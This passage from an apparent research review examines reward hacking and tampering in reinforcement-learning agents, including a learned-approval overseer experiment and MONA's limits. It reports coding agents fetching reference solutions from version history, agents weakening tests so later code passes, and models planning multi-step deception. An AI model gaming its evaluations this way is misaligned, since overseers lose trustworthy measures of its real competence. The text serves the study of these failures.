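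Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera experiment with one that had to learn what to approve. One classifier estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to tampering, and approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent never tampered, but it did the job in only 11.9% of episodes. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails has few opportunities to tamper, so the absence of tampering is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The experiment doesn't show whether longer training would bring back competence, tampering or both.

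### Coding agents that fetch the answer

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning on programming tasks, language-model agents obtained the reference source code instead of solving the problems. One method was to search the project's version history for the commit that contained the finished solution. As a result, the score no longer measured whether the agent could write the code. The reward program was intact, though, so under the definitions used here this is closer to gaming than to tampering.

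Reinforcement learning seems to make models more likely to exploit their evaluations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tool-use tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning, exploited the evaluation substantially more often.

Language-model agents lack the parts that the planning designs modify. A language model can write out a plan and predict its consequences, but no separate program scores the predictions, so designers have nowhere to insert the present reward function. The reward function is part of the training process, and the finished model can't query it. The model's information about the world is spread through the same network that chooses its actions, so there is no separate world model over which to define utility. The theorems about instrumental goals also assume an agent that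 maximizes a known quantity, and nobody yet knows what quantity, if any, a trained language model maximizes.

Training on approval doesn't need any of these parts, so designers could apply it to a coding agent now. An overseer who saw the agent search the version history for the solution could give that command a low rating, even if the copied code would pass every test. But a single command may be enough to fetch the answer, and MONA's protection against such one-step hacks depends entirely on the overseer's judgement. MONA offers more protection when the agent has to prepare in order to cheat, for example by weakening the tests early in a task so that later code passes.

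Training on approval alone might also reduce performance. In the *Agent Lightning* work, reinforcement learning raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 41.8% to 56.4%. MONA's language-model experiments don't show how much of such a gain would remain under approval-only training. They had two steps per task, while a coding agent may take hundreds. MONA also doesn't remove goals that a model has acquired elsewhere. *MONA* notes that a model with goals of its own might plan a deception over many steps even though its reinforcement learning never rewarded one.
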